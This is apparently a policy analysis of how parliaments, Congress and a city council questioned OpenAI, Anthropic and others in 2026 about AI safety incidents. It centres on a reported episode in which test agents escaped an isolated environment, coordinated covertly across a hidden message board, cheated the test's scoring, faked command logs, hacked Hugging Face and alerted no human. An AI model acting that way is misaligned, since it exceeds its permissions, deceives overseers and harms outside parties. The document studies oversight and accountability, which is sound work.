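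Two parliamentary inquiries addressed this. One, an Australian Senate inquiry into the effects of AI and data centres chaired by the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to attend a hearing in Canberra on 1 October. Hanson-Young's office said they had received written requests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Arab48's report that the inquiry had summoned them was therefore wrong in the legal sense.

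Under the Australian Senate's Privilege Resolutions of 1988, a committee invites a witness and issues a summons only if it decides that the circumstances warrant one. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that both men declined the invitation, although Anthropic asked for another date. A summons would have made little difference while they stayed in the United States.

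The joint select committee on AI, which has members from both houses and a Labor chair, Jo Briskey, held the other inquiry. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in from the US to appear before it in Sydney on 6 October and was apologetic. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that Altman's absence spared the company some publicity.

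The hearing was most useful in explaining why OpenAI told Australia so late. The company says it discovered the breach only in August, during a review of its agents' behaviour. It then waited until September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", even with partial information, and should have used channels that would reach more of the government.

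That explains the delay between August and September. The two months before that are harder to address because, on OpenAI's account, nobody knew about the breach. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email. If a committee had subpoenaed OpenAI in July for every known intrusion into an Australian system, a truthful answer would have left out the Medicare portal. A legislature can only compel information that somebody has already found, so it also needs to ask how hard the company has looked.

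Information Age reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs to help review around 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI had confirmed access to at least five Australian government websites and said it had found no others. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said by video that his company had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none.

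A committee cannot practically repeat a search of that size. It can ask what the search covered and what it would have missed, and compare the answers with the agencies' own logs. Both companies told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Orr said Anthropic would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner", and members can cite his statement if the company fails to do so.

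### The UK session of 13 October

The Commons Business and Trade Committee had trouble getting a meeting even with a British government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. On 7 September the committee complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). It had asked for the meeting in July, and the institute took almost two months to confirm it.

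On 22 September the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published letters to four companies. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" them, but the committee's own notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), describes an invitation. The committee gave the companies a week to say whether they would attend and asked for written answers in advance.

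All four came. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A Commons committee cannot order him to attend because he is a member of the House of Lords, but it could have summoned one of his colleagues instead.

The committee arranged the session so that later witnesses had to respond to earlier ones. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs immediately put their evidence to the companies, which had little time to prepare replies. AISI and senior officials came last, so MPs could ask the government about what both groups had just said.

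The companies disagreed about whether Britain needs binding rules. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), Booth-Smith said that voluntary commitments were not enough. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon wanted some measures to be mandatory, starting with incident reports. When asked directly, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was working on standards, while Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to the UK's existing sector regulators. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Wired that he had wanted to expose these differences and show that self-regulation could not be trusted. He had therefore made up his mind about part of the question beforehand, but the companies' answers are just as useful.

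Duff Gordon offered OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that the company takes safety seriously. "We found it didn't refuse enough," he said, as quoted in LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so MPs can't tell from this example what would happen if the company and an outside body disagreed.

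MPs asked about that case too. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to act if AISI or the intelligence services warned them that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing, which leaves Anthropic to judge the evidence. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could stop training or deploying a model it controlled, but that it doesn't always control models that other companies host.

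Officials gave the plainest answers. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one, even if AISI considers it dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. These admissions are stronger evidence than anything the companies said about the government's lack of binding powers, because the officials had no obvious interest in making the government's position look weak.

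The next day the committee announced an open-ended inquiry to return to unanswered questions and track commitments (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In November it published *Guardrails for Growth*, a report calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the ten gaps the report identified in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and of any duty to report incidents.

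The committee went from inviting witnesses to proposing legislation in about two months without compelling anyone. The Senate's fight with Backpage took much longer, but the two committees wanted different things. Companies will often supply a witness to discuss regulation, which some of them want, but they are less likely to volunteer records of a failure.

MPs also got information by questioning the government. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read out parts of a letter AISI had sent him that weekend. The institute believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

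### New York City uses its subpoena

Section 29 of the New York City Charter lets council committees require documents and testimony under oath. The council rarely uses this power. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (August 2026) pointed out that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had talked about stronger oversight for eight months without issuing a subpoena.

The New York City Council called five developers to a hearing on 5 October, and Meta agreed to attend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, Menin said, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February, received a subpoena. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that SpaceX replied with a letter saying it wanted to work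 with the city but wouldn't be at the hearing.

The council then announced that it would ask the state Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court, to enforce the subpoena. Two days later SpaceX agreed to testify, as TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reports. Its representative appeared by video on 16 October, eleven days after the hearing the company had missed. The council never had to prove that its subpoena was valid, so a company with no office in the city could still contest a subpoena.

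The first hearing lasted nearly ten hours. Menin asked each company to estimate the risk of the worst catastrophe. OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, answered "I don't know", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer added that the exact figure didn't matter because a 1%, 10% or 20% chance would be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", and was also unhappy with the answers on who should be liable when a model causes serious harm.

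Her irritation is understandable, but the oath could not help with that question. An oath puts a witness at legal risk for lying about facts, but a forecast is an opinion, and "I don't know" may well be true. The council would have got more from the oath by asking about past events, such as how many internal tests had ended with an agent outside its permitted systems, and on what date the company told the owner.

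The council called Musk or another SpaceX representative, and the company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its director of global government affairs. A former employee, Devin Kim, told the committee that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable output from its Grok model. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that Castillo Madrid avoided discussing Kim's dismissal and that Menin called her testimony not credible. When a subpoena lets a company choose its witness, the company will usually send someone from its policy team. The council could have named the manager who set Grok's rules on images, or demanded the written rules.

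Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* stresses that a city council can investigate only what affects the city. But New York's council was considering ten AI bills, which gave it a clear reason to question AI developers. One bill would fine a company $25,000 each time it deployed a system in the city without outside validation, as Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) explains.

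### A Canadian summons with no legal force

In Canada, a minister led the best-documented questioning of OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the year before but had not told the police. On 23 February the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said, "I have summoned the senior safety team from OpenAI" (CNA, *Canada summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after school shooting*). He was using "summoned" loosely, because a minister can only ask a company to meet, whereas a Commons committee can summon a witness.

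OpenAI did send representatives, and Solomon met Altman in March. The company promised a direct contact with the national police and a report on its new systems for spotting dangerous users. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's safety protocols. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports that by the end of that month, he was saying the institute was still working out what it would get.

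In September the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the killer's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, including a vivid description of what a shotgun would do in a classroom. Solomon's office said he had not previously known of those conversations (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). Seven months of meetings had produced apologies and new procedures but had not given the minister the central facts of the case. He may have had reasons not to ask for them, such as the police investigation, but this is still a poor result for voluntary disclosure.

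The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics was already studying AI and could have sought the conversations under its own powers. Its *Evidence* (2026) records a session with outside witnesses on 26 January, and the committee questioned Solomon on 5 February, both before the shooting. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, found it unclear whether he meant a new bill or one the government had already proposed.

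British Columbia instead sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026). If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, a California judge could order OpenAI to produce records that no Canadian legislature can compel from its headquarters. The judge could also seal those records. Canadian legislators would then have to wait for a trial, or for someone with a copy to come to Ottawa.

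## What did Congress learn when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026?

Members of Congress learned a lot about one attack by OpenAI's models but much less about how often such incidents happen. Most of the detail came from reports that OpenAI and three outside researchers published in August. The companies' replies to members' letters were late and incomplete, and neither company released the logs that members had requested.

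### The incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had switched off the safeguards that its commercial products use because it expected the models to stay inside an isolated test environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, and downloaded source code and other information.

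Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, and a week later said they had also got into accounts on other services. On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that models had reached the internet by 26 May and that one of its teams had noticed at the time.

Anthropic disclosed three smaller incidents of its own, in which its models hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Much less is public about them. One detail is that Claude, Anthropic's model, had "tried and failed" to get real money.

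### The first letters

On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) set no deadline and did not threaten a subpoena. It isn't clear whether the briefing took place, because there has been no news of one but a private briefing would leave little public trace. Ramirez signed a much more demanding letter ten days later, which suggests that she still had questions.

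Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the second letter, dated 10 August. All 29 signatories were Democrats, the minority party. The full text from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) has 23 numbered questions with 33 lettered sub-questions, and a request that OpenAI publish its logs of the incident by 24 August.

Most of the questions are good because someone could later check the answers. The members asked when the agent first reached the internet, which models took part, how many times in the past year a model inside the company acted outside its permissions, and how many of those events OpenAI disclosed to a government body. Other questions are weaker, such as the request that OpenAI commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat, which no company could honestly promise.

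By asking for the logs to be released publicly, the members also made it easier for OpenAI to refuse. Logs of a successful hack may well contain working attack methods, so a company has a decent reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason not to show them to a committee in private.

On the same day, Casar, Matsui and 20 others wrote to Anthropic. *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, a press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, lists some of the questions. They asked why Anthropic's outside evaluation partner had failed to detect the hacks, when the company could have stopped them, and what each model had been trying to do.

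### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August. Much of its reply referred to material that was already public: a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, technical reports from other companies, and METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI also told the members that it was building automated shutdown for models that misbehave, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports. For now, an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity themselves if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had already described this work in its August report.

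OpenAI probably did not release the logs. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) told the company that it had "failed to release the logs", and The Next Web reported the same. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI eventually provided some of them, but Casar is more likely to be right because he had received OpenAI's reply.

Casar's follow-up letter gave nine examples of matters that OpenAI had left unanswered. The table sorts the main questions by comparing his two letters with what OpenAI and the outside researchers had published by then.

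| What members asked OpenAI (question number) | Status on 2 September | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn that its models could get out of a test environment? (10) | Answered | By late May, when a team noticed models reaching the internet |
| What was the agents' objective? (12) | Answered | Mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, according to METR |
| Which models took part, and what did each do? (2) | Partly answered | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, which did most of the work |
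| When could OpenAI have stopped the attack? (5) | Partly answered | OpenAI admitted that early signals could have led it to respond sooner |
| What data did the models take and keep? (1h) | Partly answered | They took source code and other information; nobody said where it went |
| What prompt and scoring incentives did the models have? (12d) | Partly answered | Both August reports describe them, but neither reproduces them |
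| How will OpenAI prevent a repeat? (7) | Partly answered | Better monitoring and automated shutdown; no guarantee, and nothing about self-improving AI |
| How often have models got online without permission? (4) | Unanswered | OpenAI mentioned activity in May and June but gave no count |
| In which earlier tests did monitoring get disconnected? (8d) | Unanswered | Nothing from OpenAI |
| How dangerous did OpenAI rate these models, and were the required safeguards in place? (11) | Unanswered | No rating, date or list of safeguards |
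| How often did models inside the company exceed their permissions in the past year, and whom did OpenAI tell? (13) | Unanswered | No count |
| Has OpenAI found every unauthorised action? (18b) | Unanswered | METR called a broader pattern an open question |
| Did OpenAI inform law enforcement or any government agency? (21b) | Unanswered | OpenAI named none |

Casar counted the questions about data, prompts and prevention as unanswered, which seems slightly harsh. The 11 numbered questions missing from the table are harder to classify as answered or unanswered. One is about instructions left for later models. Casar did not list it among his complaints, which is only weak evidence that OpenAI answered it.

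OpenAI was fairly open about how this attack unfolded, but it said much less about how often its models misbehave and whether its staff followed company rules. Question 11, for instance, concerned the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. The answer would have been a rating, a date, a name and a list, which all sound easy to find. Legislators who want to write a law on incident reporting need these answers more than another account of the attack.

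OpenAI may have found the count in question 13 difficult simply because it didn't know the answer. It was still searching for past misbehaviour in October. But by its own account, it had discovered the Medicare intrusion in Australia in August, so it knew about that case when it replied to Casar. A full answer would have included it. Casar's follow-up gives no sign that the reply did, and he noted that OpenAI had declined to describe or count its earlier incidents. OpenAI could at least have written that it had found one more case and was still looking.

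Anthropic did no better than OpenAI. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, says that Anthropic released no logs and failed to fully answer most of the questions. As with OpenAI, Casar singled out the company's failure to say how many times in the past year a model inside the company had gone beyond its limits, and whom it had told. He also complained that Anthropic had not said which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer properly. Neither appears to have published a further reply.

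### What the outside researchers saw

OpenAI gave three researchers six days in its San Francisco offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

Their report ran to 91 pages, compared with 38 for OpenAI's own. They found that more than 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats.

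The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had at least once successfully faked the record of a command it ran, although METR described the faking as small in scale. No agent alerted a human. In the blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report had mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found METR's far more revealing.

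OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Greenblatt says OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, while Casar says it was 26 June to 13 July. Both could be right, since the researchers wrote, in a passage reposted by beSpacific (2026), that they had focused "mostly" on the final week. In either case, the researchers could not investigate the first message boards, which agents had been using since May, or what happened inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

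The researchers didn't have all of the models' output, and they couldn't question the unreleased model, which was involved in 95% of the attack activity. They used AI to help read the transcripts because nobody could read that many in six days. Wijk told reporters that this AI was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The models doing the analysis were similar to the ones under investigation, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out errors as a result.

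The biggest gap for Congress was that the researchers, who studied what the agents did, did not review OpenAI's internal investigation or establish when its staff knew about the unauthorised behaviour. Casar wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. No outsider has had access to the records that would show who decided to continue them and why.

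In late July, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's invitation partly met this request, but researchers who depend on a company's permission can't insist on more time or files.

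### OpenAI's side

Responding to critics, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had already "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

OpenAI deserves some credit for its disclosures. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who signed the August letter, pointed out that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. OpenAI nevertheless published facts that made it look bad, including that it had noticed models reaching the internet seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public. It also gave outsiders access, and they wrote a damning report.

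OpenAI would probably have made most of its disclosures without the letters. It gave its Black Hat talk on 6 August, before Casar wrote, and the outside researchers had already spent time in its offices in July. The letters may have had some influence on the publication of OpenAI's report, which came out on 26 August, two days after the members' deadline.

### Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley, whose Senate subcommittee covers disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September, with answers due on 1 October (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). He called it "reckless" to continue the tests after staff knew the agents had gone rogue, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the unreleased model. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both claims can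 be true, because METR drew conclusions only about the agents' behaviour in a short period.

Hawley wanted a timestamped account of the incident and an explanation of why the tests had continued. He asked for every case since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. His document requests covered internal policies, source code, logs, staff communications and OpenAI's agreements with the outside researchers. Asking for the agreements was clever, since they would show exactly what OpenAI had put off limits. The source code would probably have been far less useful to a subcommittee's staff.

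Two Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI in the same week. Richard Blumenthal asked for records and was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026). He used the incident to argue for a bill he and Hawley had introduced the year before, which would make developers submit information about advanced systems to the Energy Department before deploying them. Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge how safe the company's models were. That seems sensible, since those agencies have specialists and senators' offices mostly don't.

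Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. He said that Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators instead heard about the incident from METR's president, Chris Painter, who testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that the attack on Hugging Face was an "offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat. His testimony was useful, but he knew about the incident largely through access that OpenAI had allowed. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public.

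The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers to the 16 questions, though it may have sent some privately. Without waiting for them, Hawley used a newspaper article on 29 September to announce a bill that would make companies liable for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, users who deploy agents recklessly would be liable too, and prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. The public facts were evidently enough for him to propose the bill, but they are less adequate for deciding what counts as reckless, which depends on what the staff knew when they let the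 tests continue.

Hawley could have sought a subpoena. As a subcommittee chair he would have needed Kim's consent, and Kim had said at the hearing that voluntary measures were not enough. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted first. On 1 October, the day OpenAI's answers were due, he announced that he had issued an investigative subpoena to the company, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an industry-wide inquiry, and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information about the hack.

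Bonta later sued OpenAI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his claims that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate controls, misled the public and broke California's unfair competition law. If the case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to give Bonta the records it did not give Casar, although Congress would not automatically see them.

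### The Nvidia comparison

House leaders were much tougher on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when investigating how its chips had reached China despite export controls. Another company, Megaspeed, was under investigation for smuggling chips.

Three Republican committee chairs first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November. On 12 November they asked him to sit for a transcribed interview on 1 December and to confirm in writing by 8 p.m. on 13 November "or a subpoena will be issued". The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel received a similar letter. The coverage of Hawley's letter to OpenAI mentions no subpoena threat.

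Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in an interview on 1 December, 27 days after the first request. He appeared at a public Senate hearing two days later. By contrast, two months after the first House letter to OpenAI, Altman declined to appear before Hawley's subcommittee.

Huang appeared for questioning but provided few facts. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang said ‘I do not recall’ 138 times* reports that, by the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. In the private interview he said only that he had "seen reports" of chip smuggling, but at the public hearing he acknowledged that Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China.

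The interview did reveal some new facts. Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those with President Trump, according to WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). He promised to keep his messages from then on. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the committee also obtained a memo in which the White House advised him on testifying. The committees published the transcript on 4 December.

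The comparison can't show that a subpoena threat works where a polite letter fails. One reason is that Brian Mast, one of the three chairs, told reporters the day the letter came out that Huang had already agreed to testify. The threat might have produced that agreement or merely set a date for his testimony.

Huang also had other reasons to testify. He had just resigned over the affair, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied for him. This infuriated members of both parties, so refusing to testify a week later would have seriously harmed him and Nvidia. He also planned to use his testimony to argue against strict export controls, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026). Altman was under far less personal pressure.

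The requests were different too. Huang had to appear and answer questions, whereas Casar wanted logs and Hawley wanted thousands of pages of records, or close to that. A company can send a witness without revealing much. Huang, for example, could not recall something 138 times. We don't know how Nvidia would have responded to a demand for its internal messages, or how Altman would have responded to a letter threatening a subpoena.

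Other cases from the same autumn are mixed. New York City Council's threat of a subpoena got three developers to attend a hearing, Ya Libnan reported, but an actual subpoena did not get SpaceX to attend the same hearing, and the British Parliament needed only invitations. Threats still seem likely to help, because they make refusing riskier. It is unclear how much they help, and chairs presumably make them mostly when they care a lot and expect to win, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

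### The new majority

When Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, the people who wrote most of these letters will be in the majority. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee but would still need its chair to issue a subpoena. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his inquiry will continue only if a Democrat takes it over.

A chair who wanted to reopen the matter could easily start with Casar's nine points, which name specific records and numbers that OpenAI has had months to find. The chair could ask for the logs in confidence this time. It would also make sense to write to both companies early asking them to preserve their records, given what Huang said about his messages.

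However, the investigations that Democrats have promised are mostly about Nvidia, which dominates the members' statements from late November that Hendrix and Jackson have collected. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings. Jim Himes, his counterpart on the Intelligence Committee, said his committee would pursue the same issues "next year and beyond". Senator Ruben Gallego wants to know who traded Nvidia shares before the company announced Huang's return.

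These are reasonable things to investigate, but they concern where chips went and what the administration did about it, so Congress would learn little from them about how often models escape a frontier developer's control. Delia Ramirez, who signed both early House letters to OpenAI, is seeking to chair the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee. When she listed her investigative priorities in November, she named the department's surveillance of Americans and the contractors who help with it.

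## What does a legislature need to know about a frontier developer?

A legislature needs to know what a developer's models can do, how well the company controls them, what has gone wrong and who could stop a release. It also needs enough of the evidence to tell whether the answers are true. OpenAI and Anthropic left many of the questions from members of Congress unanswered in 2026. Better wording would not have forced them to reply, but precise questions make it harder to pass off an incomplete reply as a complete one.

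*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information that developers should report into three categories. "Development and deployment" covers how a company trains its models and what people use them for. "Risks and harms" covers test results, dangerous capabilities and incidents, including near misses. "Mitigations" covers technical safeguards and internal rules, including occasions when the rules failed. Only government would see the commercially sensitive material on development. Independent experts and other developers that also report would see the rest.

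The proposed system matches each category with documents. For an incident, the developer would hand over records of who was involved, what caused it and how the company responded. Three of the people who proposed the system were working at Google DeepMind, and they did not test it.

They wrote their list for agencies, and a legislature needs a slightly different one. It doesn't need details of a model's architecture or reward functions (the scores that steer training), which would tell lawmakers very little that they could use and would help competitors a lot. It needs more information than they asked for about how a developer uses its own models, since developers now rely on AI agents for much of their research.

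### From question to evidence

Some evidence goes out of date before a committee can get it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how long different audits stay useful. Audits of a model go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer. Audits of governance, meaning who decides and who can object, last longest and cost least. The paper's ratings come from auditing standards and earlier research, not from audits of real AI companies, but they seem about right. The table applies them to the questions a legislator might ask.

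| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds it | How fast it ages | How a partial answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What dangerous things can the best model do? | Full test results for each version, with safeguards on and off | The developer; outside testers have some | Within weeks or months | The tests may cover an older or weaker version |
| Do the safeguards work? | Results of attempts to break them, including failures, and records of when they were switched on | The developer; outside testers | Within weeks or months | Safeguards on the public product may be off inside the company |
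| What has gone wrong, or nearly? | Alerts, incident records and staff decisions, all with dates | The developer, its staff and any victims | The facts last, but the count grows as the search goes on | It leaves out whatever nobody has found |
| What may models do inside the company? | A list of models in use, their permissions, the number of runs and the share monitored | The developer alone | Within weeks | "Internal use only" may include access to training code |
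| How much AI research does AI do? | The share of tasks that agents finish without help, and how much of the work humans check | The developer alone | Within months | Heavy use of agents may not mean faster research |
| Could someone steal the model weights? | A list of people and systems with access, plus the results of attempted break-ins | The developer, its security contractors and cloud hosts | Within months, or at once if systems change | A security certificate may not cover every copy |
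| Did the company follow its safety framework? | The version in force at the time, the model's risk rating, sign-offs and exceptions | The developer and its board | Slowly | The company may have loosened the rule first |
| Who can stop a release? | Written authority, minutes, objections and overrides | The board and senior managers | Slowly | An organisation chart won't show whether anyone has ever said no |

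A committee that expects a dispute with a developer should pay close attention to the ageing column. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, three more would come out during a dispute as long as the Senate's with Backpage. The test results would then describe an obsolete model, but the minutes of the meeting that approved it would be just as useful as before.

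A legislature with few technical staff has good reason to start with governance and compliance, because the records are short and a lawyer can read them. These records won't show whether a model is dangerous, since a company could hold thorough meetings about inadequate tests.

A single answer about a fast-moving subject soon goes out of date, so a legislator should ask for the same figure every few months. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures measure only spending. A legislator can't learn from them how much faster the research went, or whether anyone checked what the agents produced.

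### Four levels of access

Published summaries are the easiest evidence to get. They include safety frameworks, the reports companies issue with new models, and blog posts about incidents. They help establish what a company has promised and whether its statements conflict, but the company chooses what to include.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. They work for organisations that evaluate or advise on AI, so they have some stake in the matter, but the events of 2026 support their argument. They want each finding to specify the version of the system, the conditions of use and what the evaluators left out. A finding about one version would not apply to the next. A legislator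 who reads that a company "tested the model and found it safe" could ask for those details.

The next level is the underlying documents, such as full test reports, risk ratings, minutes and staff messages. A subpoena is a good way to get these. They can show what staff knew and when, which a summary is unlikely to include. But a document can be wrong, as when a log of safety checks shows that monitoring was running although somebody had disconnected it.

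To find that out, someone has to inspect the logs and systems, usually on the developer's premises and under its supervision. An inspector can check whether an alert reaches a person, or whether a former employee's password still opens the folder with the weights. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the three researchers who examined OpenAI's agents in July had this kind of access, but they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A legislature that relies on an inspection should therefore find out who wrote the questions.

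OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to bring evaluators inside their companies, but none had arrived by late that month, as Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* noted. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

In direct testing, outsiders run their own experiments on the model, which can range from typing in prompts to examining the model's internal calculations. This is the best check on claims about capabilities and safeguards, but it does not show who approved a release.

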